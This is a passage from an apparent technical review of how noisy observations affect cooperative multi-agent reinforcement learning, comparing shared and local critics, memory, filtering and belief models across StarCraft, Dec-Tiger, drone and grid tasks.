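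Noise of 0.05 left the return almost unchanged but roughly halved the F1 score for the notes, possibly because of how the reward is composed. It has one part for pressing the right keys, another for keeping the fingertips close to their target keys, and a deduction for energy use. A small error in a joint reading can make a finger miss its key but still leave it close enough to earn much of the second part. The researchers did not report how each part changed, so this explanation is untested.

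The multi-agent test included only the lowest of the benchmark's three standard noise levels, 0.05. In the benchmark's single-agent tests, errors in the hands' actions and starting positions harmed PPO most. That ranking was based on reward, so it may understate how much observation noise affects the notes.

### Win rates at four noise levels

Li's study of StarCraft II battles comes closer to a full curve of performance against noise. It compares QMIX, HYGMA and SIGMA without noise and with Gaussian noise at three different standard deviations (σ). The figures are percentages of battles won.

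| Battle | Method | No noise | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2.5 | σ = 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units against 6 | QMIX | 79.87 | 35.64 | 40.00 | 11.87 |
| | HYGMA | 96.88 | 88.75 | 83.13 | 0.25 |
| | SIGMA | 95.63 | 94.37 | 90.00 | 66.25 |
| 8 units against 9 | QMIX | 83.13 | 82.26 | 65.89 | 16.25 |
| | HYGMA | 98.45 | 88.12 | 77.50 | 23.75 |
| | SIGMA | 97.24 | 95.00 | 91.87 | 94.37 |

QMIX and SIGMA are not independent learners, because QMIX uses the true state in training, and SIGMA also gives each agent information from its teammates while it acts.

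Li plots win rates rising during training at σ = 5.0, so those policies were trained under noise. Li also says the results come from "individual training runs for each setting", which suggests that the agents were trained separately at σ = 1.5 and σ = 2.5 too, though the paper doesn't say so explicitly. If so, each row shows four different policies, and luck in any one training run can distort it.

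Win rates did not always fall as noise grew. QMIX won more often at σ = 2.5 than at σ = 1.5 in the smaller battle, and SIGMA won more often at σ = 5.0 than at σ = 2.5 in the larger one. More noise cannot raise the best score a team can reach, so these rises must come from training or from chance in the test battles. The effect of noise also differed between battles. At σ = 1.5, QMIX lost 44 percentage points in one and less than one in the other. Li calls the results preliminary and plans to repeat the experiments with several runs.

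The noise levels are also very high. *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent's observation in another battle from the same benchmark as 96 numbers between −1 and 1. If the true value of each number is spread evenly over that range, its variance is 1/3, and it accounts for 13% of the variance in the noisy reading at σ = 1.5, 5% at σ = 2.5 and 1.3% at σ = 5.0. At σ = 5.0, an agent would have to average 75 independent readings of an unchanging quantity before the signal was as strong as the noise.

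SIGMA's 94% win rate in the larger battles at that level is therefore puzzling. The game gives each agent an exact list of the actions it can take, which reveals which enemies are in range, and the noise probably doesn't affect that list. *SMACv2* also showed that agents can do well on some of the original StarCraft maps using only their identity and the time step. But QMIX had access to the same information and won only 16%.

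SIGMA's agents may also have had correct information that QMIX's agents lacked. Li's formulas for grouping agents and combining their readings use oᵢ, the symbol for the clean observation, although the agents are supposed to receive only the noisy one. The program may have used the clean observation too, or this may just be loose notation.

### The shape of the decline

A win rate can fall suddenly even if the agents' play gets worse gradually. Suppose a team's margin over its opponent varies from battle to battle with a standard deviation of 1, and the team wins whenever the margin is above zero. If noise lowers the average margin from 2 to 1, 0, −1 and −2, the win rate goes from 98% to 84%, 50%, 16% and 2%. It drops 14 points in the first step and 34 in the second, though the play got worse by the same amount each time. QMIX's decline in the larger battle, from 83% to 82%, 66% and 16%,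 may follow this pattern. HYGMA's fall from 83% to almost zero in the smaller battle could also reflect a failed training run.

Performance without noise becomes a poorer guide to performance under noise as the noise grows. Li and colleagues tested shared-critic methods on robot hands, drones, traffic lights and power grids, and compared each policy's return in clean conditions with its return under 13 kinds of disturbance. Policies that did better in clean conditions also did better under mild disturbance, but this relation was weaker for disturbances that reduced performance more.

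They also found that robustness can keep changing after the return without noise has levelled off. Two policies that perform equally well without noise may therefore lose performance at different rates as noise grows, because one trained for longer.

### Do errors spread from one agent to another?

Li argues that cooperation links the effects of noise, even when the errors are independent. SIGMA applies this idea when building the group summaries that its agents use while acting. It first groups agents by the cosine similarity of their observations. Within each group, it lets the agents' representations interact and then averages them. Finally, an attention step exchanges information between the groups.

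Averaging reduces independent errors, as it does with sensor readings, but not an error that the whole group shares. Li tested parts of the method by removing them. Performance fell most when all the agents were put in one group, and fell less when the groups were random.

The changes noise caused in action values were more closely correlated within groups than between them, which is evidence that the effects were linked. The gap was wide in the smaller battle, as the earlier figures show, and narrower in the larger one, where the correlations were 0.35 within groups and 0.27 between them. When Li reassigned the agents to random groups of the same sizes for the analysis, the gap nearly vanished in both battles.

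This doesn't show that cooperation creates the link. The analysis uses SIGMA's groups, so the agents were presumably SIGMA's own, in which case all members of a group receive the same summary. An error in one member's observation enters that summary and changes the whole group's action values. Random regrouping cannot rule out this explanation, because it leaves the summaries unchanged. A proper test would need agents that share nothing while acting.

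Li also found that noise affected some groups more than others. The average difference between groups, relative to the average effect, was 1.02 in the smaller battle and 1.09 in the larger one, compared with 0.77 and 0.80 for random groups. This is a reason to expect that it matters which agent is impaired, though the comparison measures changes in action values, not battles lost.

Both measurements hold the situation fixed, so they leave out the most obvious way for an error to spread. A robot that misreads its surroundings goes to the wrong place, which changes what its teammates see. Li and colleagues come closer to measuring this. To measure what they call resilience, they start a new episode from the state that agents reached under a disturbance, remove the disturbance and record the return. Some policies recovered well from bad positions but failed when the disturbance continued, because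 small errors kept misleading them. Others coped with continuing disturbance but could not recover from an unusual starting position. Under severe disturbance, a policy's robustness to continuing disturbance was a poor guide to its resilience.

Agents that observe less of one another may be less affected by noise. *Exploiting Local Observations for Robust Robot Learning* (2023) treats the wheeled base and the arm of a single robot as two agents, and argues that local observations make the pair more robust. It compares this setup with two agents that both observe the whole system and with a single controller for the whole robot, including when the arm fails. A base that never receives the arm's readings cannot react wrongly to them. The experiment concerns the failure of a whole part, but the same reasoning applies to a noisy sensor that only one agent reads. Sharing readings lets teammates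 correct an error but can also spread it to them.

### One faulty agent

One agent with impaired readings can make its whole team lose, even when agents don't share readings. Lin and colleagues tested this on a team of five StarCraft units that was trained with QMIX and won 98.9% of its battles. They trained an attacker to find the actions by one unit that would most harm the team. They then altered that unit's readings just enough to make it choose those actions, and the team lost every battle. The unit typically left its teammates, hid until they were nearly beaten and then walked into the enemy's sight.

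To separate the effect of bad actions from the difficulty of causing them, Lin and colleagues also controlled the unit directly, for 500 games under each rule:

| What the one unit does | Average team reward | Battles won |
|---|---|---|
| Acts as trained | 20.00 | 99.80% |
| Acts at random | 11.10 | 3.40% |
| Takes the action it values least | 10.52 | 1.00% |
| Follows the attacker's policy | 9.39 | 0% |

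The second row is the most relevant to random noise. If a sensor's readings carried no information, the unit's moves would depend little on what was happening in the battle, although they might be less erratic than random moves. The reward fell by less than half while the win rate fell almost to zero, probably because the two sides had identical units and the team had little strength to spare. The unit's four teammates also kept the policies they had learned alongside a competent fifth unit.

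The attack changed readings by only 0.09 on average. Gaussian noise with σ = 1.5 changes a reading by about 1.2 on average, yet in Li's test QMIX still won 36% and 82% of its battles when every agent had noise of that size. The battles differ, and Li's agents had probably trained with the noise, but errors chosen by an attacker are far more harmful than random errors of the same size. Deliberate errors are not always so harmful, though. When Lin and colleagues altered the readings by a standard method that does not aim for any particular bad action, the team still won 28.7% of its battles.

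*Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) directs its attacks at critical agents because a poor action by one agent need not make the team fail. Li cites *Measuring the Robustness of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems under Partial Agent Failure* (Barta, Nagy and Gulyás, 2025) for the finding that similar impairments to observations can have different results depending on which agents they affect. An average over all possible faulty agents can therefore hide one whose failure would be disastrous.

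The effect of noise also depends on how the team is scored. Suppose five agents each guess which of two hidden states they are in, using independent signals that are right 90% of the time, and one sensor then becomes useless. If all five agents must be right, the team's success rate falls from 59% to 33%. If a majority is enough, it falls only from 99% to 97%. When all five must be right, the agents can raise their success rate to 50% by ignoring their signals and all naming the same state. However, the four agents with working sensors have to know about the fault to make this change.

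Li and colleagues overstate the evidence that robustness to a small disturbance of every agent doesn't carry over to a larger disturbance of one. They call the two abilities uncorrelated, but their test shows only that the correlation was lower between the two kinds of disturbance than within each kind, and this result is barely statistically significant.

In Motokawa and Sugawara's second experiment, the teammates did have a chance to adapt. Four DA3-DQN robots trained on an open floor of 20 × 20 cells alongside two robots that wandered and never collected anything. The disturbance came from the two wandering robots rather than the sensors, which also identified each robot.

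The four robots learned to treat capable teammates and wanderers differently. When a capable robot was near the closer of two objects, a trained robot gave it an attention weight of 0.125 and went for the farther object. When a wanderer was there instead, the trained robot gave it a weight of only 0.028 and took the closer object. Over 1,000 episodes, the four robots roughly divided the floor among themselves. The average reward rose by 3.91%, presumably compared with plain DQN.

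The same two robots wandered throughout training, so the others could learn to use their labels to ignore them. A robot whose sensor failed after training would still have the label of a capable teammate, and the others might keep leaving objects for it.

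## Do teams trained with a shared critic withstand noise better?

A direct test would train teams on the same task at several noise levels, varying only the noise and whether the critics are local or shared. The closest experiment so far is the 2026 study by Saleh Abadi and colleagues, which varies both the noise and what the critic receives.

### One critic with two readings

Saleh Abadi and colleagues worry that a critic with access to the true state rewards behaviour that agents cannot reproduce from their own observations. They say the agents rely on the critic and perform worse once it is gone. But the critic does not choose actions, so it can only do harm during training, by pushing agents towards the wrong actions.

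The TANDEM method evaluates one critic network twice at every step. The network's input is a list with one entry for the overall situation, one for each agent and one for each task. The state evaluation uses the whole list and produces G, an estimate of the advantage of an agent's action. The local evaluation masks whatever that agent does not observe and produces L, a second estimate of the same advantage.

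A gate then decides how much of each to use:

χ = tanh( max(−GL, 0) / m ),

where m measures the typical spread of the products GL in the current batch (their median absolute deviation). Training uses the mixture χG + (1 − χ)L.

If G and L have the same sign, χ is 0 and the agent learns from the local reading alone. If instead G = −2, L = 1 and m = 2, then χ = tanh(1) ≈ 0.76 and the mixture is 0.76 × (−2) + 0.24 × 1 = −1.28. The local reading alone would have made the action more likely, but the mixture makes it less likely. The idea is that opposite signs indicate a misleading local view, so the gate can't correct a mistake that both readings share.

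### Results in the sampling task

In the sampling task, three agents move through an unknown field and earn its value at each new location. Saleh Abadi and colleagues also trained versions of TANDEM with the gate forced fully open or fully closed, so that the agents learned from only one reading. These are the returns in 100 test episodes:

| Learner | No noise | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
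| MAPPO | 39.19 | 37.42 | 31.68 |
| TANDEM, local reading only | 41.16 | 40.32 | 36.71 |
| TANDEM, state reading only | 41.16 | 40.21 | 36.92 |
| TANDEM, with the gate | 41.16 | 38.87 | 37.79 |
| COMA | 17.97 | 20.34 | 9.09 |

The noiseless version also gives each agent a view of the nearby field, so the fairest comparison is between the two noisy versions. MAPPO's return fell by 15% from the lower noise level to the higher, while the return with the local reading fell by 9%. On its own, this would suggest that a local critic copes better with noise.

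The results with the state reading remove most of the support for that conclusion. Agents that learned from it alone lost 8%, and at both noise levels they scored within about 0.2 of the agents that learned from the local reading. MAPPO's critic also receives the true state, yet at the higher noise level MAPPO scored 5.2 points lower than TANDEM with the state reading. So most of MAPPO's deficit must come from something other than the information its critic receives.

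Differences in the networks may explain why MAPPO and TANDEM scored differently. MAPPO's critic has two plain layers and outputs one value for the whole team, while TANDEM's critic uses attention over the list of entries and outputs a value for each agent. Their policy networks also differ. However, an attention critic does not guarantee a good result, since COMA uses the same kind and scored far lower.

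Luck is another possible explanation, since each score comes from a single training run. Testing on 100 unseen layouts makes the score of a given policy more reliable, but a second run might have produced a different policy. MAPPO's final policy at the higher noise level may have been an unlucky one. It scored 31.68 in the tests, below MAPPO's average return of 33.56 over all of training, which includes the early episodes when it had learned little. That average return fell by 8% between the two noise levels, about half the drop in the final tests.

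### How local the local reading is

The version of TANDEM that learns only from the local reading is still far from an independent learner, because training fits both readings to the same target, a return estimated using the state reading. An independent learner would have to build its target from its own estimates.

Saleh Abadi and colleagues trained a version in which the local reading had its own target. The share of the variation in returns that the local reading could predict fell from 0.79 to 0.73 at the lower noise level, and from 0.77 to 0.63 at the higher one. The team's final return fell by only about one point at both levels. However, this version kept the gate, so its agents could still learn from the state when the readings disagreed. No reported version combined a closed gate with a local target, the combination that would have been closest to a local critic.

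The mask removes information about distant things from the critic's input but adds no sensor error to the rest. The agents act on disturbed observations, but the masked critic receives the exact position and velocity of its agent and the exact positions of any teammates in range.

Doubling the noise hardly changed how often the two readings disagreed. Their advantages had opposite signs in 25.9% of cases at the lower noise level and 25.3% at the higher. The readings seem to differ mostly because the local one omits the field at both levels, which probably explains why the extra noise had so little effect. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a critic that has to learn from noisy observations.

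The agents also have no memory, so they can't average successive readings, and they share one set of policy weights. The paper reports no results for an independent learner. Its statistical correction covered three more learners trained outside the centralised pattern, but the results table omits their scores.

The state reading did seem to help in some tasks without sensor noise. In the larger search task, where four agents look for six targets with accurate short-range sensors, agents that learned from the state reading scored 9.10, compared with 7.14 for those that learned from the local reading. With the full method, the local reading could predict only 4% of the variation in returns there, compared with 77% in the noisier sampling task. A local critic may therefore hurt more when it lacks important information than when its agent's sensors are inaccurate, but this evidence is weak because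 each version was run only once.

### Learning when to listen

Dec-Tiger, the game in which two agents can listen for a tiger, with 85% accuracy, before opening a door, tests whether a team learns to gather noisy information at all. Phan and colleagues trained teams on a version that lasts at most four steps. By its rules, some simple plans have these expected returns:

| Plan | Expected return |
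|---|---|
| Open an agreed door at once | −15 |
| Listen once, then each agent opens the door its signal favours | −14.18 |
| Listen twice, then do the same, with ties broken at random | −16.18 |
| Listen at all four steps | −8 |
| Listen three times, then each agent opens the door its signals favour | 0.05 |
| Listen twice, then open a door only if one's own two signals agree, and otherwise keep listening | 5.06 |

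Learning is difficult here because the team has to get through a stretch where more listening brings little or no reward before it can discover the better strategies. A team that opens an agreed door at once would gain less than a point by listening first. A second round of listening lowers the score, because two signals with random tie-breaking are no more accurate than one and the team loses 2 points for the extra round. With three signals, each agent picks the safe door 94% of the time, and the agents open different doors in only 11% of episodes. An agent can do even better by waiting when its signals conflict.

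Phan and colleagues compared QMIX, three related value-based methods and MAPPO, all of which use the true state in training. Over 50 runs, these methods averaged about −15, and their agents learned to open the same door regardless of what they had heard.

The researchers' own method, AERIAL, averaged about 0. A team earns the same by listening three times, though a mix of better and worse runs could also produce that average. Phan and colleagues give the optimum as 4.8, slightly less than the last plan in the table earns, probably because their figure is for the usual form of the game, which continues after a door opens.

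AERIAL is a modified form of QMIX in which the mixing network receives the agents' memories instead of the true state. Each agent's recurrent network stores its memory as a list of numbers and updates it with every observation. Unlike the tiger's position, these memories change when the agents listen, so the estimated value of the team's situation can change too.

An attention layer first combines the agents' memories, because they are not independent. Each agent hears the tiger on the left 50% of the time, so if their signals were independent, agent 1 would hear left while agent 2 heard right in 25% of cases. The actual figure is 12.75%, because both are listening to the same tiger. Without the attention layer, AERIAL averaged about −8, and in most runs the agents listened at all four steps and never opened a door.

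AERIAL still trains centrally, since the mixing network takes every agent's memory as input at once. Its success helps show what information a shared evaluator should receive, but not that a team can do without one.

Phan and colleagues also tested a version that received the true state together with the agents' raw observations and actions. In theory, a critic with this information can avoid the bias of one that sees only the state, but this version also ended at about −15. Bias alone therefore can't explain the failures. The network also has to extract useful information from a long and mostly irrelevant input, and the recurrent networks may have already extracted much of this information for AERIAL.

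Lyu and colleagues provide the more direct comparison. They trained actor-critic teams on Dec-Tiger, with 20 runs using local critics and 20 using a shared critic that received all the agents' histories. The teams with local critics did better. The teams with the shared critic eventually stopped listening and opened an agreed door on the first step.

Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the shared critic's more variable updates. When both policies keep shifting, the agents rarely open the correct door together, so the critic assigns a low value to listening and then opening. That is plausible, but the experiment uses only one level of hearing accuracy. If the difference between the critics were smaller for teams trained at 90% or 95% accuracy, there would be stronger evidence that noise causes the difference.

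### StarCraft with reversed readings

Phan and colleagues also built MessySMAC, a noisy version of the StarCraft battles. Measured values in the agents' observations change sign with a probability of 15%. An agent can recognise some of these errors, such as an impossible negative health value, but a reversed direction to an enemy looks like any other direction. Each battle also begins with ten random moves, during which the enemy can attack.

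The researchers trained teams on six maps, both with and without these changes, for two million steps. On the original maps, MAPPO won between 61% and 90% of its battles on five maps and 20.5% on the hardest. On the altered maps, it made notable progress on only one, where two units face 64. MAPPO was already unusually strong on the original version of that map, winning 90% of battles compared with QMIX's 59%.

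AERIAL did best on all six altered maps. On the original maps it was usually close to the best method, so replacing the state with memories did little harm there. The version given raw histories did worst on every altered map, which again suggests that performance depends on how easily the network can use its input.

The random opening moves alone may have disrupted MAPPO's training and caused its poor results, even without the noise. Phan and colleagues varied the noise and the opening moves separately, but only for AERIAL, AERIAL without attention, QMIX and QPLEX, another value-based method. With the ten random moves kept, all four won less often as the probability of a reversed reading rose, and AERIAL had the highest average win rate at every level. So among centrally trained teams, the choice of input to the shared evaluator affects performance under noise. The experiment included no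 independent learners, which might have done better or worse than MAPPO.

### When the local critic fails

The strongest case for a shared critic comes from a physical control problem. In *Decentralized Aerial Manipulation of a Cable-Suspended Load using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, three 0.6 kg drones carry a 1.4 kg load on one-metre cables, and their performance collapsed in training when a local critic replaced the state-based one.

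This comparison comes closer than most to isolating the effect of the critic's input. In both cases the drones shared one policy network, and the local critic was also a single network shared by all three. An independent drone would have to train its own critic on its own flights, which might be harder still. The published evidence consists of training curves, so it's hard to say how reliably the collapse would recur.

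The true state gives the critic the other drones' positions and movements, and how fast the load is moving and turning. A drone observes none of this directly. The information matters a lot here because a pull on one cable soon affects every drone. In Dec-Tiger, by contrast, knowing what the other agent heard mostly helps the critic predict whether the team is about to be lucky. This difference could explain why the shared critic helped in one task and not the other, but neither experiment tests that explanation.

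In the drone experiments, the researchers gave policies different numbers of recent observations to test whether memory helps. They trained each policy for two billion steps and tested it ten times in a second simulator, which adds sensor noise, air disturbances and delays. The length of the history made little difference, but the experiments didn't vary sensor noise.

The researchers suggest that the load's current position and orientation already reveal enough about what the other drones are doing. Memory can also average out sensor errors, so longer histories should have helped if that had been important in this test. The noise was probably too small for averaging to matter, and the researchers leave higher noise to future work. Their real flights don't settle the question either, because an accurate motion-capture system measured the load's position 100 times a second.

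Access to the global state helped the critic much more than it helped the policies. Drones given the global state while flying learned about as well as drones with only local observations. After one drone failed in flight, the policy with the global state had an average position error of 1.50 m, compared with 0.67 m for the local policy. The researchers attribute this difference to the local policy not depending on the failed drone's readings. A team may therefore benefit from joint information during training and still be more robust when it acts without it.

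### How much a task hides

The other experiments by Lyu and colleagues cover a wide range of tasks, with 20 runs per method. They mostly test partial views rather than sensor errors, but they help show when the choice of critic matters.

In some tasks, agents hardly need the information they can't observe. Two agents that must meet on a grid can both go to the centre and wait, even if neither can see the other. In Find Treasure, one agent stands on a switch that opens a door while the other goes through. A good policy for either task can rely on the latest observation alone, so a state-based critic introduces little bias, as in the original StarCraft battles.

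In two other tasks, Antipodal and Cross, agents navigate to separate targets and lose reward if they collide. Teams with local critics reliably learned a good solution, while some runs with a shared history-based critic struggled. For most of the journey, the obvious move for each agent is also the best move for the team, so the shared critic added little useful information. Its values still varied with every teammate's position, which made the updates less stable.

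The Cleaner task had a similar outcome. Agents earn reward for each new square they visit in a maze with two separate paths, and the best plan is for each agent to take a different path. With the shared critic, both agents ended up on the longer path. Lyu and colleagues argue that the variable updates made agents less consistent in following their own paths, so it became safer for both to take the longer one.

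In some tasks, an agent needs information about its teammate that it cannot observe, and a purely state-based critic is biased in these tasks. In Recycling, two agents have to act together to collect a large item, but each knows only its own battery level, so it has to use its memory to judge whether its teammate can help. The agents did not learn to collect the large items with any kind of critic. In Box Pushing and Cleaner, agents observe only the cells around them and have to estimate where their teammates are or which paths they will take.

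A biased critic can also help a team by accident. In Move Box, agents with a state-based critic pushed the box to the farther target for 100 points, while agents with either kind of history-based critic settled for 10. Lyu and colleagues suggest that bias or variance can sometimes move a team out of a poor equilibrium. A good score with a shared critic therefore doesn't always mean that the critic evaluated the agents' actions more accurately.

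Local and shared history-based critics performed about equally well in most tasks, so we shouldn't infer too much from the exceptions, especially Dec-Tiger, a small game with unusually severe penalties for failing to coordinate.

### Recent comparisons

Newer studies still disagree about which kind of critic is better, even when they don't test noise. In *CoRe-MARL* (2026), agents with memory redistribute resources among the centres of a network. MAPPO's average return over the last 100 training episodes was −5.68, compared with −17.81 for independent PPO. The practical difference was smaller. MAPPO's final policy provided 11.4% more service across the network, although it improved service at the worst-served centre by 31%.

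*CAMAR* (2025) studies agents that find routes past obstacles and one another. MAPPO did best and independent PPO came second, but two other shared-critic methods, MADDPG and MASAC, reached their goals less often than the independent versions of the same algorithms. The researchers point out that a shared critic has to evaluate the combined states and actions of all the agents, an input that grows with the size of the team. Together with independent PPO's wins over MAPPO in *TABX*, these results suggest that the effect of a shared critic depends on the task and the learning algorithm even without added noise.

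The largest recent study of robustness tested only methods with a shared critic. In 2025, Li and colleagues ran more than 82,000 experiments with MAPPO, MADDPG and HAPPO, which is related to MAPPO but designed for agents of different kinds. The disturbances included Gaussian observation noise. MAPPO and HAPPO did better than MADDPG when observations were disturbed, but MADDPG was more robust to disturbed actions. Having a shared critic therefore doesn't determine how well a team copes with noise.

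Li and colleagues also found that in 9 of their 18 tasks, training settings such as the learning rate mattered more than the choice among these algorithms. A fair comparison of local and shared critics would therefore require tuning each kind separately. If both used settings chosen for MAPPO, the independent learners could look fragile for reasons unrelated to their critics.

We found no study from 2025 or 2026 that trains both independent and shared-critic learners at the same series of noise levels. Motokawa and Sugawara trained object-collecting robots independently at several noise settings, but had no shared-critic team for comparison. Li's SIGMA study measured how QMIX's win rate fell under noise, but included no independent learner. We can't combine the two results because the tasks, kinds of noise and learning algorithms all differ.

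The main comparisons are as follows:

| Task | Noise | Critics compared | Result | Confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling a field | Uniform error of 0.1 or 0.2, in training and testing | MAPPO's state-based critic; TANDEM's critic with a state or local reading | The two readings gave nearly equal returns; MAPPO scored lower | Local reading is noise-free and has a centralised target; networks differ from MAPPO's; one training run; no independent learner reported |
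| Dec-Tiger, as tested by Phan and colleagues | Hearing is 85% accurate | State-based methods; AERIAL, which uses the agents' memories | About −15 for state-based methods; about 0 for AERIAL | All methods train centrally; one noise level |
| Dec-Tiger, as tested by Lyu and colleagues | Hearing is 85% accurate | Local; shared history-based | Local critics did better | One noise level; severe penalties for poor coordination |
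| StarCraft battles | Readings reversed with probability 15% | State-based methods, including MAPPO; AERIAL | AERIAL did best on all six maps; MAPPO progressed on one | Ten random opening moves; no independent learner |
| Carrying a load on cables | Not varied | Local; state-based | The local critic fell short and collapsed | Drones share policy and critic weights; results given only as training curves |
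| Antipodal, Cross and Cleaner | Not varied | Local; shared history-based | Local critics were more reliable | Tests partial views and coordination, not sensor error |
| Redistributing resources | Not varied | Independent PPO; MAPPO | MAPPO did better | No test of sensor error |
| Finding routes | Not varied | Independent and shared-critic versions of several algorithms | MAPPO beat independent PPO; MADDPG and MASAC did worse than their independent versions | Result depends on the algorithm; no test of sensor error |

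## What can a single agent do to cope with noisy observations?

An agent acting alone can remember earlier observations, infer the hidden state from them, ignore some of its inputs, or train its policy to be less sensitive to errors. None of these methods requires a teammate's data while the agent acts, but some require the true state during training, which a team without a shared critic may not have.

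### Averaging over time

Suppose an agent takes k readings of a quantity that doesn't change, and each reading has an independent error with variance σ². The variances of independent errors add up, so the sum of the errors has variance kσ². Dividing the sum by k divides its variance by k², so the average error has variance

kσ² / k² = σ² / k.

The average of four readings, each with a noise standard deviation of 1, therefore has an error variance of 1/4, or a standard deviation of 0.5. It is as accurate as one reading from a sensor with half the noise.

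Averaging can also help a team coordinate. In the signal game, a team whose signals are right 70% of the time scores at most 0.5. If each agent gets three independent signals and goes with the majority, it is right 78% of the time and the team scores 0.61. With five signals each, the team scores 0.70. Each agent is more accurate, so the agents agree more often without communicating.

Averaging works less well when the world moves. Suppose the quantity changes at each step by a random amount with variance 0.1, and each reading has noise variance 1. The average of the last k readings then has an error variance of

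1/k + 0.1(k − 1)(2k − 1)/(6k).

The first term is the remaining noise, and the second comes from readings that are out of date. The total falls from 1 for a single reading to 0.32 for six, and then rises. With 31 readings it is slightly above 1, so the agent would do better using only its latest reading.

It is better to give recent readings more weight. The agent can keep a running estimate m and update it with each new reading y:

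m ← m + g(y − m).

In this example the best g is about 0.27, which gives an error variance of 0.27. Using this g is equivalent to running a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving quantity, after the filter's gain has settled to a constant value.

Averaging cannot remove an error that stays the same across readings. If half of the noise variance comes from a fixed miscalibration, averaging four readings of a constant quantity reduces the total variance from 1 to 0.625, and no number of readings reduces it below 0.5. A robot could correct the miscalibration only by comparing the sensor's readings with something it already knows, such as the position of a wall.

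### What recurrent networks learn

A recurrent network can learn to use its memory as this kind of filter. In a common type, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), each memory cell c follows the rule

c ← f·c + i·g,

where g is new content computed from the current input, and the gates f and i are numbers between 0 and 1. If g is roughly the latest reading, f is 0.73 and i is 0.27, the cell computes the running estimate above. The gates also depend on the input, so the network can learn to give less weight to an implausible reading.

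An independent learner can train its memory without joint information, because it can adjust the memory's gates using its own history and rewards. But it will learn to filter noise only if its training includes noise.

Rodić's (2025) bachelor's thesis from Delft, *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Proximal Policy Optimization to Test-Time Corruptions*, compared memory with noise injection, which means adding random errors to the readings during training. Rodić trained single PPO agents to balance a pole on a cart and to drive in highway traffic, with and without an LSTM for memory, and with and without added noise. Each version had five training runs of 100,000 steps. Rodić then tested the agents with several levels of Gaussian noise.

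The table shows how much higher or lower PPO with memory scored than plain PPO when both trained without noise:

| Noise in the test | Pole balancing | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −229 | not given |
| 0.1 | −248 | −4.9 |
| 0.2 | −259 | −6.3 |
| 0.3 | −63 | +2.1 |
| 0.4 | +121 | +4.2 |
| 0.5 | +132 | +3.6 |

On the pole task, plain PPO's score fell from nearly 500 without noise to about 160 at the highest noise level. The version with memory must have scored about 270 without noise and 290 at the highest level. Noise didn't lower its score, but without noise it scored little more than half as much as plain PPO.

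This doesn't show that the memory filtered out noise. The agent had trained on accurate readings, so training didn't reward averaging them. Its low score without noise suggests that its policy was still far from good after 100,000 steps, and a policy that makes poor use of its readings loses little when they get worse.

Noise injection helped more clearly. On the driving task, plain PPO's score fell from about 30 to 10, while PPO trained with noise still scored over 18 at the highest noise level. Adding memory to noise injection made little difference. The thesis is inconsistent about which version was the most robust overall, and it gives the training noise as 0.1 in one place and 0.2 in another. Training with noise also greatly harmed PPO in Glossop and colleagues' similar pole task.

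Li and colleagues compared teams whose networks had memory with teams whose networks did not, on 18 tasks, and found no general advantage for either. Their teams, too, trained on clean observations. The drones carrying a load on cables probably faced too little sensor noise for longer histories to matter. So neither study tests memory in teams that train with substantial noise, where it should help most.

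### Learning to infer the hidden state

A recurrent policy has to learn from rewards what to remember, and rewards reveal little about the hidden state. Pritz and Leung (2025), in *Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, train a separate belief model for this purpose. Their method works as follows:

1. The agents move at random for a short period, and the researchers record each agent's history together with the true state.
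2. Each agent's model learns to reconstruct the state from the history. During this phase, an encoder that receives both the history and the true state summarises what the history leaves uncertain in a few numbers, z. A decoder then estimates the state from the history and z. Training also keeps the values of z close to a standard random distribution.
3. The researchers discard the encoder. The agent now draws several values of z at random, and the decoder turns each one into an estimate of the state and a measure of its uncertainty. The average of these outputs is the agent's belief.
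4. Each agent learns to act from its current observation and its belief, with no further access to the true state and no messages.

In the last step, the agents use a version of I2Q, a form of Q-learning for agents that train separately. Each agent first learns the value of moving from one situation to the next, whoever caused the move. It then favours the best outcome its action could lead to if its teammates play their part. This makes it less likely to give up a good action because a teammate made a mistake.

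Pritz and Leung tested the method on four tasks:

- **Oracle:** One of three treasures on a grid is valuable, and an agent has to visit a fourth corner to find out which. The answer is visible for only one step.
- **Gathering:** The agents collect treasures scattered across a grid, but can see only the parts near an agent.
- **Escape Room:** The agents explore a grid to find keys and an exit.
- **HoneyComb:** Ten agents earn more by reaching the same goal together, but only two of them know which goals are the most valuable.

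The belief method reached higher final returns in the first three tasks than I2Q and hysteretic Q-learning, both with recurrent networks, though it learned more slowly in Gathering. Each method had three training runs. In Oracle, the average belief before the visit was near the midpoint of the three treasures, with high uncertainty. After the visit, the beliefs clearly distinguished the three locations.

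All the methods did poorly in HoneyComb. The eight uninformed agents could learn about the valuable goals only by watching the two informed ones. But the belief models were trained on random moves, which reveal nothing about what an agent knows. A belief model may therefore fail when the useful information is in teammates' behaviour, which changes as they learn.

The first phase brings centralised information back into training, because the belief model needs the true state. It needs this only for a short period, whereas a shared critic needs centralised information throughout training. The two comparison methods never received the true state, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of a belief model from the benefit of the extra information. All the agents in Oracle and Gathering also act on one common observation, so those tasks don't test whether agents can form good beliefs from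 separate views.

The tasks have no sensor errors either. In principle, a belief model suits noisy sensors well. From noisy readings labelled with the true contents of each cell, it could learn how likely a cell is to hold an object after one report of it, or two in a row. A warehouse operator would have to survey the floor to make those labels, and do so again as the sensors wore out. I2Q is less suited to noise because it assumes a deterministic environment. With random readings, an agent that favours the best possible next observation could overvalue actions that happened to be followed by favourable sensor errors, much as distributed Q-learning does in the signal game.

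### Ignoring some inputs

If an agent never receives a sensor's readings, errors in them can't mislead it, but it also loses any useful information they contain.

Suppose the best action is x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent quantities with mean 0 and variance 1. The agent reads x₁ exactly, but its reading of x₂ has noise variance σ². Its mean squared error then depends on how it treats that second reading:

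| Treatment of the noisy reading | Error in general | Error when σ² = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust it fully | σ² | 4 |
| Ignore it | 1 | 1 |
| Multiply it by 1/(1 + σ²) | σ²/(1 + σ²) | 0.8 |

Ignoring a noisy reading is better than trusting it fully when the noise variance is above 1, but giving it the right weight is always at least as good as either. An agent can learn that weight by training with the noise, so removing an input is most useful against faults that the training didn't include.

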